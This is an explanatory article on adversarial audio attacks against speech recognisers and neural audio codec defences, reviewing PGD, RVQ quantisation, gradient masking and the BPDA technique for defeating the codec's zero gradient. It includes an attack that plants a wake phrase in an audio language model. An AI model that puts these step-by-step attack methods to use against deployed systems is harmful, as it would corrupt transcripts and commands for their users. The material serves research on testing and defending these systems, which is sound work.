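# Adaptive adversarial attacks on neural audio codec defences for speech recognition

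## Speech recognisers, adversarial audio and the codec placed in front

A speech recogniser is a model that turns recorded speech into text. Dictation, captioning and voice assistants all depend on one. Someone who knows a model's inner workings can compute a faint sound that changes the transcript when added to a recording, while a human listener still makes out the original words. Researchers call this sound an adversarial perturbation.

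Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, described an early attack on DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser. They could turn any recording into another, more than 99.9% similar to it, that DeepSpeech transcribed as any phrase they chose. The best earlier attack, Houdini, could only steer the transcript towards phrases that sounded like the original.

One family of countermeasures leaves the recogniser unchanged and cleans the audio first. A codec defence does this by passing the audio through a neural audio codec, which is a learned compressor. An encoder network compresses the speech, a quantiser turns the result into a short sequence of discrete codes, and a decoder network rebuilds the audio from them. Compression discards detail, which may include a faint adversarial perturbation. Much of the appeal is that the recogniser does not need retraining.

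Let x be a recording, stored as a list of samples between -1 and 1, and let y be its true transcript. Let f be the recogniser and C the codec. The undefended system computes f(x), and the defended one computes f(C(x)). An attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, so the defended system computes f(C(x + δ)). In practice C also includes resampling, because the codecs discussed here mostly run at 24,000 samples a second and the recognisers at 16,000.

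### Two recognisers and their losses

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested codec defences in front of two recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. These models are useful for explaining the attacks because they produce text in quite different ways.

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that works on the raw waveform. Convolutional layers reduce the audio to about 49 vectors a second, each summarising 25 milliseconds. A Transformer, a network in which each position can draw on all the others, then adds context, and a final linear layer gives every vector a probability for each character. The model therefore makes far more predictions than there are letters, and the training data does not mark which instant belongs to which letter. The connectionist temporal classification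 (CTC) loss does not need those marks. CTC converts a frame-by-frame path of characters to text by merging repeated characters and then removing a special blank symbol, written here as "-", so "cc-att" and "-caa-t" both become "cat". It adds up the probabilities of all the paths that produce the right text, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that sum.

What matters to an attacker is that this loss is differentiable. As *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) points out for DeepSpeech, which also uses CTC, gradients of the loss allow an attack to work character by character across the whole length of the recording. (wav2vec 2.0 does contain a quantiser of its own, which could confuse matters here. It only supplies targets during pre-training. The path from audio to text stays continuous.)

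Whisper, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, starts from a spectrogram: 80 frequency channels, recomputed every 10 milliseconds. An encoder processes the spectrogram, and a decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each prediction depends on the audio and on the tokens already written. The training loss, as *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) sets out, is the standard cross-entropy between predicted and true tokens:

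L = −Σₙ log p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

The loss is near 0 when the model gives every correct token a probability near 1, and it grows as the correct tokens become less likely.

An attack keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the audio to increase the same losses that training reduces. Prescott and colleagues use CTC loss to attack wav2vec 2.0 and token cross-entropy to attack Whisper.

### Word error rate, and why attackers do not optimise it directly

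The harm that people care about is wrong words, and the usual measure is word error rate (WER). Align the output with the true transcript, count the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I, and divide by the number of words n in the true transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / n

WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit on how many extra words a recogniser can insert. If the true transcript is "stop the car" and the recogniser outputs "please do not stop the red car now", the output contains all three true words plus five insertions, so WER is 5/3, or 167%. With MP3 compression in front of Whisper, Prescott and colleagues measured mean WERs of 104.69% and 107.46% at the two largest budgets of an adaptive attack. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at roughly ±17 and ±14 points. A few transcripts with many inserted words could produce that pattern, so a mean above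 100% does not mean that every word was wrong.

WER also depends on how the text is normalised. It penalises any mismatch with the reference text, including harmless differences of style, so Radford and colleagues standardise both texts before counting errors. This step alone cut WER by up to 50 percent on several datasets. Absolute WERs from two papers with different text normalisers are therefore hard to compare, though it is safer to compare clean and attacked audio within one paper.

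Why not maximise WER itself? Because it is a count. A tiny change to the audio usually leaves the transcript, and so the count, exactly where it was, and a flat function gives no direction in which to move. The loss does vary smoothly, which is why attackers use it as a proxy. It is an imperfect one, in both directions:

- The loss can rise while the words stay the same. If a correct token falls from probability 0.95 to 0.60, its contribution to the loss grows about tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.51, yet it is still the most likely token.
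- The words can go badly wrong for a modest rise in loss. The attacks on Whisper use teacher forcing: when computing the loss at each position, they supply the correct earlier tokens. In actual transcription Whisper has only its own earlier output to go on, so one early mistake can derail everything after it, and the loss does not count that knock-on damage.

Experiments should measure both the loss and the transcription errors, because a stalled loss may mean the attack is failing to optimise, and a rising loss does not guarantee wrong words.

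### What the attacker is trying to do

Attacks come in two sorts. An untargeted attack wants any wrong transcript. It looks for a perturbation that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

where L is the recogniser's loss on the true transcript. A targeted attack has a particular phrase y′ in mind and solves

minimise L(f(x + δ), y′) under the same limit.

Untargeted and targeted attacks need different measures of success. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) tested both on Whisper. It scored untargeted attacks by WER and counted a targeted attack as a success only if Whisper output the target phrase exactly. Producing an exact phrase is much harder than causing errors. A defence might reliably stop an attacker from planting a chosen command and still leave the transcript full of errors, so results for one goal should not be applied to the other.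 Prescott and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

The budget ε is the most that any sample may change, a limit called an ℓ∞ bound. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* instead writes the targeted problem with an ℓ2 bound, which limits the total energy of the perturbation but lets individual samples change a lot. On the scale from -1 to 1, ε = 0.001 is a thousandth of the loudest possible value, or about 33 of the 32,768 steps that 16-bit audio has on each side of zero.

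It is questionable to call the largest of these perturbations "small". Prescott and colleagues scored their attacked audio with PESQ, an automatic estimate of perceived speech quality on which the clean recordings get 4.64. For the attack on Whisper, the score was 4.12 at ε = 0.001, 2.85 at 0.005 and 1.59 at 0.02. The audio at ε = 0.02 is badly degraded, and it would be odd to call that perturbation imperceptible.

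### One step of projected gradient descent

The workhorse method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is slightly off for untargeted attacks, which climb the loss instead of descending it. Each step does the following:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ. It has one entry per audio sample, and the entry's sign tells the attacker whether raising that sample would raise or lower the loss.
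2. Move every sample by a fixed amount α in the helpful direction: δ ← δ + α · sign(g). A targeted attack subtracts instead.
3. Project: wherever a sample of δ has left the range from -ε to ε, put it back at the nearest end.
4. Clip x + δ to the range from -1 to 1, so that it remains valid audio.

Prescott and colleagues start δ at random values within the budget, set α = ε/40 and take 100 steps. With ε = 0.001, each step moves a sample by 0.000025. If a sample of δ is at 0.00099 and its gradient is positive, the step takes it to 0.001015 and the projection returns it to 0.001. A hundred steps can move a sample by up to 2.5ε, and the allowed range is 2ε wide, so every sample can cross the full range.

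The direction of the changes causes far more of the damage than their size. To check this, the same paper compared PGD with random noise drawn from the same range, using 1,000 recordings of read English from the LibriSpeech test set and no codec. On clean audio, WER was 5.25% for Whisper and 3.94% for wav2vec 2.0.

| Budget ε | Whisper, noise | Whisper, PGD | wav2vec 2.0, noise | wav2vec 2.0, PGD |
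|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5.28% | 6.75% | 3.89% | 5.77% |
| 0.001 | 5.21% | 38.46% | 3.89% | 10.06% |
| 0.005 | 5.51% | 76.78% | 4.02% | 17.38% |
| 0.01 | 5.60% | 82.09% | 4.43% | 23.23% |
| 0.02 | 6.14% | 95.52% | 5.23% | 34.12% |

Differences in loudness can explain little of the gap between PGD and random noise. PGD's perturbation is louder at the same budget, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, because PGD tends to push samples out to ±ε while random noise mostly stays inside. But noise at ε = 0.02 raises Whisper's WER by less than one point, while PGD at a quarter of that budget raises it by more than 70 points.

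*There is more than one kind of robustness* also found that Whisper's tolerance of everyday noise does not extend to optimised perturbations, though it measured perturbation size differently. When the speech was 40 decibels above the perturbation, or 10,000 times its power, PGD raised the Whisper models' WER by 35 to 89 percentage points. Under white noise, the same models did considerably better than a baseline trained on less data.

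The gap between the two recognisers is also large. Whisper's token-by-token decoding may contribute, because errors can compound, but the models also differ in training data, input and loss, and these figures are not enough to separate the causes. A codec defence that looks good in front of wav2vec 2.0 starts from a much easier position than one in front of Whisper.

### What the attacker knows

Everything so far assumes a white-box attacker, who has the recogniser's weights and can compute gradients through it. Such an attacker can treat a codec placed in front of the recogniser in two ways, and what we can conclude from an experiment depends on which one it uses.

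A non-adaptive attacker ignores the codec and runs PGD on L(f(x + δ), y), which involves only the recogniser. The experimenter then tests the finished audio on the defended system, f(C(x + δ)), which the attacker did not optimise against, even if they had perfect knowledge of f. This measures how well a perturbation designed for the recogniser alone still works once the codec is added.

An adaptive attacker optimises the system that is really there:

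maximise L(f(C(x + δ)), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

Only the inserted C is new, but the attacker now looks for perturbations that do harm after compression. The quantiser inside C passes back no useful gradient, so the attacker needs a usable substitute, called a gradient surrogate, and a poor surrogate makes the attack weak. Because "adaptive" describes only the attacker's aim and knowledge, an adaptive attack can still be weak.

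An attacker without white-box access has no gradients from the target, though they might be able to submit audio and read back a transcript, perhaps with confidence scores. They have to estimate a direction for the perturbation from many queries, or build it on another recogniser and hope that it transfers. This attacker differs from the non-adaptive attacker in the codec experiments, who has every weight of the recogniser but leaves the codec out of the calculation. A result against one does not measure how the system would hold up against the other.

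### Inside the codec

A neural codec has three parts. The encoder E turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, one for each frame, or short stretch of audio. The quantiser, the only discrete part, replaces each vector with an entry, or a sum of entries, from a fixed list. The decoder G turns the result back into a waveform.

The simplest quantiser would pick the nearest vector from a single codebook, a learned list of vectors, but that codebook quickly becomes too large to be practical. *SoundStream* (2021), which introduced the design that later codecs build on, gives the example of a codec that produces 6,000 bits and 75 frames a second. Each frame gets 80 bits, so a single codebook would need 2⁸⁰ entries.

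Residual vector quantisation (RVQ) gets the same 80 bits from eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each, 8,192 vectors in all. It works in stages. Start with the encoder's output for one frame, r₁ = E(x). At stage k, the quantiser Qₖ picks the entry of codebook k nearest to the current residual rₖ, and the remaining error goes on to the next stage:

qₖ = Qₖ(rₖ)

rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ

After N stages, the quantised vector is the sum of the chosen codebook entries, z = Σₖ qₖ for k from 1 to N, and the decoder produces C(x) = G(z). The first codebook captures the coarse shape and each later one refines it. An operator can change N, the RVQ depth, and keep the same decoder, because z has the same dimensions however many terms are summed. The output is rough when N is small and becomes a closer copy of the input, including the attacker's perturbation, as N increases.

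*Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) gives the bitrate, in bits per second, as the frame rate times the number of codebooks times the base-2 logarithm of the codebook size. Three codecs come up repeatedly in work on defences.

EnCodec, introduced by Défossez, Copet and colleagues in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022), is designed to compress general audio in real time while keeping it sounding good. At 24 kHz it produces 75 frames a second and uses up to 32 codebooks of 1,024 entries, or 10 bits each. Prescott and colleagues use six codebooks when they compare codecs at matched bitrates, which gives 75 × 10 × 6 = 4,500 bits a second, or 4.5 kbps. EnCodec was trained at 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and 24 kbps, corresponding to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 codebooks. The model can run with six codebooks, but it was not trained at exactly that depth.

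Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues introduced DAC (the Descript Audio Codec) in *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN* (2023). They wanted one model for speech, music and environmental sound, with fewer audible artefacts. Their main version runs at 44.1 kHz, but the defence experiments use the 24 kHz version, whose frame rate and codebooks match EnCodec's.

In *Moshi*, Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) built Mimi to produce compact speech tokens for a spoken dialogue model, so they trained Mimi's first codebook to match features from WavLM, a speech model that captures linguistic content. Their configuration has eight codebooks and a very low frame rate.

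| Codec | Frames per second | Entries per codebook | Codebooks | Bitrate | Training aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 24 kHz | 75 | 1,024 | up to 32 | up to 24 kbps | general audio in real time |
| DAC, 44.1 kHz | 86 | 1,024 | 9 | 8 kbps | high fidelity for all audio |
| DAC, 24 kHz | 75 | 1,024 | up to 32 | up to 24 kbps | as above |
| Mimi, 24 kHz | 12.5 | 2,048 | 8 | 1.1 kbps | speech tokens carrying linguistic content |

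Codecs with the same number of codebooks, N, can compress audio by different amounts. Six codebooks give 4.5 kbps in EnCodec but about 0.8 kbps in Mimi (12.5 × 11 × 6 = 825 bits a second). Prescott and colleagues have to run Mimi with 32 codebooks, four times the number in the *Moshi* configuration, to reach a comparable 4.4 kbps. A graph of WER against N therefore shows different codecs at different compression levels for the same N.

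The RVQ formulas also fit some of these codecs better than others. EnCodec follows them as written. DAC first projects the vector down to a few dimensions and normalises its length, so it chooses the nearest codebook entry by angle within that smaller space. Mimi runs its linguistic codebook in parallel with a seven-stage RVQ and adds the two outputs. An attack that models the quantiser has to reproduce these details.

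All three papers describe "adversarial" training, in which a second network learns to tell decoded audio from real audio and the codec learns to fool it. This is unrelated to adversarial perturbations. None of the training schemes includes attacks on a speech recogniser, so any protection the codecs give one is a side effect of learning to compress.

### A quantiser small enough to do by hand

In a simplified codec, the encoder outputs a single number, which is quantised with two codebooks, {-1, 0, 1} and {-0.3, 0, 0.3}. If the encoder outputs 0.62, the nearest entry in the first codebook is 1, which leaves a residual of 0.62 − 1 = −0.38. The nearest entry to that residual in the second codebook is −0.3, so the quantised value is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

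If a perturbation moves the input to 0.63, the first stage still picks 1, the residual becomes −0.37, the second stage still picks −0.3, and the output is still 0.7, so the perturbation has no effect. Every input between 0.5 and 0.85 gives 0.7. A region whose inputs all share one output is called a cell.

An input of 0.49 is slightly closer to 0 than to 1, so the first stage picks 0 and leaves a residual of 0.49. The second stage then picks 0.3, so the output is 0.3.

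| Encoder output | First choice | Residual | Second choice | Quantised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.51 | 1 | −0.49 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.62 | 1 | −0.38 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.63 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

When the input moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the output jumps by 0.4, twenty times as far. So the quantiser erases a perturbation that stays inside a cell and amplifies one that crosses a boundary. The second codebook reduces the jump, since with the first alone the output would go from 0 to 1. It also makes the cells smaller. With one codebook, everything from 0.5 to 1.5 comes out as 1, so the quantiser can erase much larger perturbations.

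A real codec does this with vectors of a hundred or more dimensions, dozens of times a second, and the attacker controls the waveform from which the encoder computes those vectors. A perturbation built without regard to the codec crosses boundaries only by accident. An adaptive attacker tries to cross the boundaries that change the words, but the flat cells make them hard to find. At 0.62, the slope of the output is exactly zero, so the gradient gives no information about the boundary at 0.5.

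## What a codec removes when the attacker ignores it

Codec defences work best against non-adaptive attackers, who ignore the codec. The idea of using a codec as a defence is older than neural codecs. MP3 discards sounds that people are unlikely to hear, and attackers want their perturbations to be hard to hear, so researchers wondered whether MP3 would discard the perturbations too.

### Early results with MP3

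Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *ADAGIO*, tested compression as a defence against Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on DeepSpeech. They took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and altered each one to produce five randomly chosen target phrases, one at a time. Without a defence, DeepSpeech output the exact target phrase 92.45% of the time. It never did so after the audio was compressed with MP3 or the speech codec AMR.

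The 0% means that MP3 blocked every planted phrase. But attacked audio still had a WER of 78.0% after MP3, nearly twice the 40.0% for clean audio put through MP3. AMR did somewhat better on attacked audio (66.6%) and worse on clean audio (48.8%).

Das and colleagues assumed a non-adaptive attacker, arguing that an adaptive version of the attack was prohibitively slow and often failed to converge. But in the same year, Carlini and Wagner produced adversarial examples that survive MP3 compression. These needed about 15 decibels more distortion, which makes the perturbation five to six times larger in amplitude.

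The fullest early test of MP3, *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues, 2020), gave a more modest result. It used a simple attack that takes one large gradient step instead of PGD's many small ones. The researchers perturbed the spectrogram-like features that the recogniser takes as input, converted the result back into audio, and compressed it to 24 kbps. They measured character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words.

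A recogniser trained on uncompressed audio had a character error rate of 17.8% on clean speech and 70.5% on the attacked features. Converting those features to audio lowered the error rate to 62.2%, and MP3 compression then lowered it to 57.4%. The paper's headline figure, a relative reduction of 18.58%, covers both steps, but the conversion to audio accounts for 8.3 of the 13.1 points and MP3 for only 4.8. Across four recognisers, each trained on audio with a different level of compression, the MP3 step lowered the error rate by 4.8 to 6.6 points.

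They also tested MP3 on speech with ordinary noise, and it increased the errors every time. They take this as evidence that MP3 reduces only adversarial noise, but the errors may instead have increased because MP3 damaged the speech itself, and the recogniser had never encountered MP3 in training. With brown noise (a low rumble) 30 decibels below the speech, the error rate was 17.9%, almost the same as for clean speech, and MP3 raised it to 25.3%. The noise was doing hardly any harm that MP3 could remove or worsen, so damage to the speech probably accounts for most of the 7.4-point increase.

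Any compression defence does some harm of this kind, so it helps only if it removes more harm than it adds. On these numbers, 24 kbps MP3 was a poor choice for anyone who expects most recordings to be clean.

### EnCodec in front of an audio language model

Neural codecs produced much more striking results. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts audio as well as text. They optimised four seconds of speech-free noise to make the model output the wake phrase "Hey Qwen". The model samples its replies at random, so they generated ten for each condition. With no defence, all ten replies contained the phrase, both for the original file and for a copy they played through a laptop speaker and recorded on a phone.

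They then passed both versions through EnCodec at five bitrates:

| EnCodec bitrate | Codebooks | Attack success, original file | Attack success, recorded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kbps | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 kbps | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 kbps | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 12 kbps | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 24 kbps | 32 | 50% | 0% |

On the original file, changing the sample rate by 40% or more also stopped the attack every time, but a change of 20% in either direction left it fully effective. A noise-reduction filter at three-quarters strength left it fully effective too, and at full strength the attack still worked 70% of the time.

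EnCodec probably disrupts the attack by rebuilding a sound with roughly the same character but without the exact waveform that the attack depends on. Quietness alone doesn't explain the effect, because the noise was the entire input and had a budget of ε = 0.1, five times the largest that Prescott and colleagues used. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that a lossy codec preserves its own internal representation and discards perturbations made to the waveform. According to *Latent-Mark* (2026), neural codecs also remove inaudible watermarks, because they act as filters that keep meaning and drop imperceptible variation.

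This is still weak evidence for a general defence. The whole table comes from one target phrase, with ten replies per cell, so "50%" is five replies. An attack also counted as successful only if it produced the exact phrase, and attacks of that kind are the easiest to disrupt. The input contained no speech, so the experiment could not show whether EnCodec would damage it.

Sadasivan and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about these defences could design an attack to get past them. They had seen this happen with time shifts. Noise optimised without shifts failed when they shifted it at test time, but noise optimised with shifts kept working. They did not run the equivalent experiment with EnCodec.

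### Five compressors in front of two recognisers

Prescott and colleagues provide the evidence most directly relevant to speech recognition. For their non-adaptive test, they took the PGD audio from their comparison with random noise and passed it through a compressor before transcription. The recognisers were the base-sized versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, and the 1,000 recordings were split roughly equally among the speakers. They used the neural codecs as published, with no extra training on attacks or on this dataset.

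Random noise had barely affected either recogniser without a codec, and Prescott and colleagues repeated this control with the neural codecs in place. At every RVQ depth, the noisy audio gave about the same WER as clean audio passed through the same codec. When PGD audio gives a much higher WER, the cause is therefore the optimised pattern of the perturbation, not merely the presence of noise.

The results at ε = 0.001 are as follows, with 95% confidence intervals. PESQ compares the audio that Whisper receives with the clean original.

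| Defence | Bitrate | Whisper WER | wav2vec 2.0 WER | PESQ (Whisper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.46% ± 5.15 | 10.06% ± 0.73 | 4.12 |
| MP3 | 8 kbps | 19.59% ± 1.28 | 17.51% ± 1.08 | 1.50 |
| Opus | 4.5 kbps | 19.22% ± 1.25 | 16.66% ± 1.04 | 1.39 |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 4.5 kbps | 10.53% ± 0.84 | 5.67% ± 0.53 | 2.47 |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 4.5 kbps | 11.07% ± 0.86 | 6.28% ± 0.57 | 2.93 |
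| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 4.4 kbps | 8.94% ± 0.74 | 5.17% ± 0.49 | 3.33 |

Neural codecs remove most of the effect of PGD on Whisper. The attack raises WER by 33 percentage points over the clean rate, but with a neural codec in place WER is only 4 to 6 points above it. Some of that remaining increase must come from the codecs' own damage to the speech, so the attack's contribution may be smaller still.

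Judging by the confidence intervals, the codecs probably help Whisper partly by preventing transcripts with many inserted words. Without a defence, the interval of ±5.15 points on 1,000 recordings implies a standard deviation of about 83 points between recordings. If every recording's WER lay between 0 and 100%, a mean of 38.46% would allow a standard deviation of at most 49. Some undefended transcripts must therefore have a WER far above 100%, which requires many inserted words. With EnCodec, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 14.

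PGD hurts wav2vec 2.0 far less than Whisper. MP3 and Opus raise wav2vec 2.0's WER under attack from 10.06% to 17.51% and 16.66% respectively, so a user would do better with no defence. The three neural codecs reduce it to between 5.17% and 6.28%, compared with 3.94% for clean audio without a codec. With MP3 or Opus, both recognisers end up at similar WERs even though PGD affects them so differently. That would make sense if most of the remaining errors came from the compression, which is severe enough to bring PESQ down to 1.5 or below.

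Mimi has the lowest WER in both columns, but the ranking of the three neural codecs is not very certain, because EnCodec's and DAC's intervals overlap for both recognisers, as do Mimi's and EnCodec's for wav2vec 2.0. Audio quality, measured by PESQ, does not settle the ranking either, since DAC scores higher than EnCodec but has a slightly higher WER. The recognisers transcribe the output of all three codecs far better than the attacked audio, even though that output is further from the clean recording by PESQ.

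The comparison with MP3 and Opus needs some care because 4.5 kbps suits neural codecs but not Opus. Bitrates are matched as closely as possible, to rule out the explanation that neural codecs do better only because they keep more data. MP3 cannot go below 8 kbps, so it ran at a higher rate; the paper's description of the set-up gives 4.5 kbps for MP3, but its tables and discussion give 8. In the Opus standard, Valin, Vos and Terriberry put the bottom of the codec's range at 6 kbps, for narrowband speech. Its quality is already dropping steeply by then. In *Code Drift*, O'Reilly, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) measured a PESQ of 4.17 for Opus at 24 kbps, 3.72 at 12 and 2.30 at 6 on a set of read English speech.

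A defender has no particular reason to stop at 4.5 kbps, because the codec's output goes straight into the next model and does not have to be transmitted. The experiment shows that neural codecs are the better defence at very low bitrates, but it leaves open how they would compare with Opus at 12 or 16 kbps. At those bitrates, Opus does much less damage to speech but might also let more of the perturbation through.

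These recordings are also clean, read English. A neural codec might add errors of its own on noisier speech, as MP3 did for Andronic and colleagues. The uniform-noise control doesn't test this well, because noise at these budgets added few errors even without a codec.

The codec still helps against a realistic kind of non-adaptive attacker, one who prepares audio against a publicly available copy of Whisper without knowing that a particular service runs a codec first. Against this attacker, the operator gets a large reduction in errors without changing the recogniser.

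### Why an intermediate number of codebooks did best

The operator can adjust the defence by changing the RVQ depth N. Prescott and colleagues tested nine depths, from 2 codebooks to 32. Under non-adaptive PGD, WER often followed a U-shaped curve as N increased, with its lowest point at an intermediate depth.

Both sides of the U make sense if we split the difference between the defended audio and the clean original into two parts. With C_N for the codec using N codebooks,

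C_N(x + δ) − x = [C_N(x) − x] + [C_N(x + δ) − C_N(x)]

The first bracket is the damage the codec does to clean speech, and the second is what remains of the perturbation after the codec. With few codebooks, the codec may erase most of the perturbation, but it distorts the speech so badly that the recogniser makes mistakes anyway. Adding codebooks shrinks the first bracket. If the codec reproduced its input exactly, the first bracket would be zero and the second would equal δ, so the whole perturbation would reach the recogniser.

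The one-number quantiser from the previous section, with codebooks {-1, 0, 1} and {-0.3, 0, 0.3}, shows the same trade-off. Suppose the clean value is 0.75 and an attack moves it to 0.90. With the first codebook alone, both values come out as 1, which removes the perturbation but leaves the clean value off by 0.25. With both codebooks, 0.75 comes out as 0.7 and 0.90 comes out as 1.0. The second codebook reduces the error in the clean value to 0.05, but the two outputs now differ by 0.3, twice the size of the original perturbation.

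The equation describes differences between waveforms, but WER does not depend only on their size. A small remnant of an optimised perturbation can raise WER more than a large amount of blur. The equation therefore explains why a U-shape is plausible, but it does not predict where the lowest point will fall or guarantee that there is one. Prescott and colleagues found a U-shape in several combinations of codec, recogniser and budget, but not in all.

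Sadasivan and colleagues' experiment agrees with the right-hand side of the U, since their attack got through EnCodec only with all 32 codebooks. The experiment could not show the left-hand side because the input contained no speech to blur.

The best depth for one codec is a poor guide to the best depth for another, because the same N compresses audio far more in Mimi than in EnCodec. Mimi's result in the table above comes from its deepest setting, N = 32. A depth chosen from these curves would also be best only against attackers who ignore the codec, because the intermediate optimum largely disappears under a stronger attack.

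### Counting the codes that change

WER measures the end of the process. To see what an attack does inside the codec, one can compare the codes for the clean recording with the codes for the attacked one and count how many differ. This is the codebook change rate:

change rate = (codes that differ between x and x + δ) / (frames × N)

EnCodec with six codebooks encodes one second of speech as 75 × 6 = 450 codes. If an attack changes 90 of them, the rate of changed codes is 20%. The first version of the paper by Prescott and colleagues reported this rate and its rank correlations with WER, but the current version uses neither. A rank correlation measures whether conditions with more changed codes also tend to have more transcription errors, regardless of the exact amounts.

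An attack has to change some codes to change the transcript, because the decoder works only from the codes. If none of them change, the recogniser receives exactly the same audio as before. But a correlation between changed codes and errors doesn't show that changing more codes causes more errors, or that a codec with steadier codes would be a better defence.

The perturbation budget ε is a confounder. A larger ε makes it easier for the attacker to corrupt the transcript, and it also pushes more of the encoder's output across cell boundaries. If we pool results from several budgets, transcript errors and code changes will rise together even if most of the changed codes are harmless. Codebook depth could create a similar pattern, because later codebooks are less stable and using more of them also preserves more of the perturbation.

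There is good evidence that many changed codes are harmless, or at least inaudible. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) encoded the same short slices of speech twice, once alone and once as part of the full recording. With six codebooks and no attack, EnCodec gave the same code only 47.43% of the time, although listeners would struggle to tell the two reconstructions apart.

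The instability gets worse in deeper codebooks. Agreement was 61.49% for the first three codebooks. The averages that Liu and colleagues give for six, eight and eleven codebooks imply agreement of about 33% for the fourth to sixth and 12% for the ninth to eleventh. A change rate that weights every codebook equally will therefore include many changes in fine detail, which may have little to do with the words.

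*LILAC* (2026) reports that decoding audio and encoding it again also changes the codes in almost all existing codecs. O'Reilly and colleagues found that the codecs whose codes changed most when recordings were shifted by up to two milliseconds tended to be the ones whose audio degraded least over 25 rounds of encoding. This is only another correlation across codecs, but it goes against the idea that steadier codes mean better audio.

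With RVQ, every code can change while the output stays the same. If the second codebook in the one-number example is replaced with {-0.5, 0, 0.5}, an input of 0.49 becomes 0 + 0.5 and an input of 0.51 becomes 1 − 0.5. Both codes differ, so the change rate is 100%, but the quantised value is 0.5 in both cases. In a real codec the cancellation would rarely be so exact, but a later codebook can often compensate for a different code from an earlier one. The change rate also gives a swap between two nearly identical sounds the same weight as a swap that turns one consonant into another.

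Intervening on the codes would give a clearer answer. One could change the same number of codes at random, in the same codebooks, and see whether WER rises as much as it does under attack. One could also restore the clean codes in an attacked recording, one codebook at a time, and see which restoration repairs the transcript. If restoring the first codebook fixed most of the words, the thousands of changes in the later codebooks would matter very little.

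## Treating the codec as the identity when computing gradients

An adaptive attacker runs PGD on L(f(C(x + δ)), y), the loss of the whole defended system. This requires a gradient through the codec, but the quantiser makes that gradient zero almost everywhere.

### Why the gradient is zero

Write the codec as C(x + δ) = G(Q(E(x + δ))), with encoder E, quantiser Q and decoder G. Let g be the gradient of the recogniser's loss with respect to the audio it receives. The chain rule carries g back to the perturbation one part at a time. Each part contributes a Jacobian, a table of how strongly each of its outputs responds to each of its inputs:

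∇L = J_Eᵀ J_Qᵀ J_Gᵀ g

The encoder and decoder are ordinary neural networks with useful Jacobians. J_Q is all zeros, so the whole product is zero.

To see why, take a single codebook with entries c₁, c₂ and so on, and an encoder output e. The quantiser picks entry c_k when e is closer to it than to every other entry c_j, which means ‖e − c_k‖² < ‖e − c_j‖². Expanding both sides and cancelling ‖e‖² leaves

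2(c_j − c_k) · e < ‖c_j‖² − ‖c_k‖²

This inequality is strict, so it still holds for every j after a small enough change to e. The quantiser therefore still outputs c_k, and its derivative is exactly zero. The exceptions are ties, where e is equally close to its two nearest entries. The output jumps at these points and has no derivative, but they take up no volume, so the derivative is zero "almost everywhere".

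Adding RVQ stages still leaves the gradient at zero almost everywhere. The second stage receives the residual e − q₁, which changes with e, but its choice of nearest codebook entry is piecewise constant, like the first stage's. The quantised vector is therefore a sum of constants until one of the choices changes.

If an experimenter ran PGD on this gradient, every step would add α · sign(0) = 0. The perturbation would stay at its random starting point, so the attack would be random noise, which barely raises WER even without a codec, and the defence would look almost perfect. This is an extreme case of gradient masking, where a system appears robust because the attacker's gradients are useless, even though harmful inputs exist.

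Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) had already met this problem in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, when training networks with units that make hard yes-or-no decisions. The derivatives of these units are also zero almost everywhere. One of the four solutions they compared was a heuristic called the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at the unit's output to its input. EnCodec's designers used the same method to train their encoder, which could not otherwise have learned from errors measured after the quantiser.

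*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that some papers use "straight-through estimator" to mean setting the derivative to 1, while others use it for a more principled estimator designed for random binary units. Work on codec defences uses the first meaning.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned this trick into a general attack, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They tested it on image classifiers, starting with defences that clean up the input and return something close to it, so that C(x) ≈ x. If the output is close to the input, they reasoned, the derivative of the identity function may be a good enough stand-in for the derivative of the defence. For a codec, one step would go as follows:

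1. Run the real codec on x + δ, quantiser included, to get C(x + δ).
2. Run the recogniser on that audio and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate through the recogniser only, which gives the gradient with respect to the audio it received.
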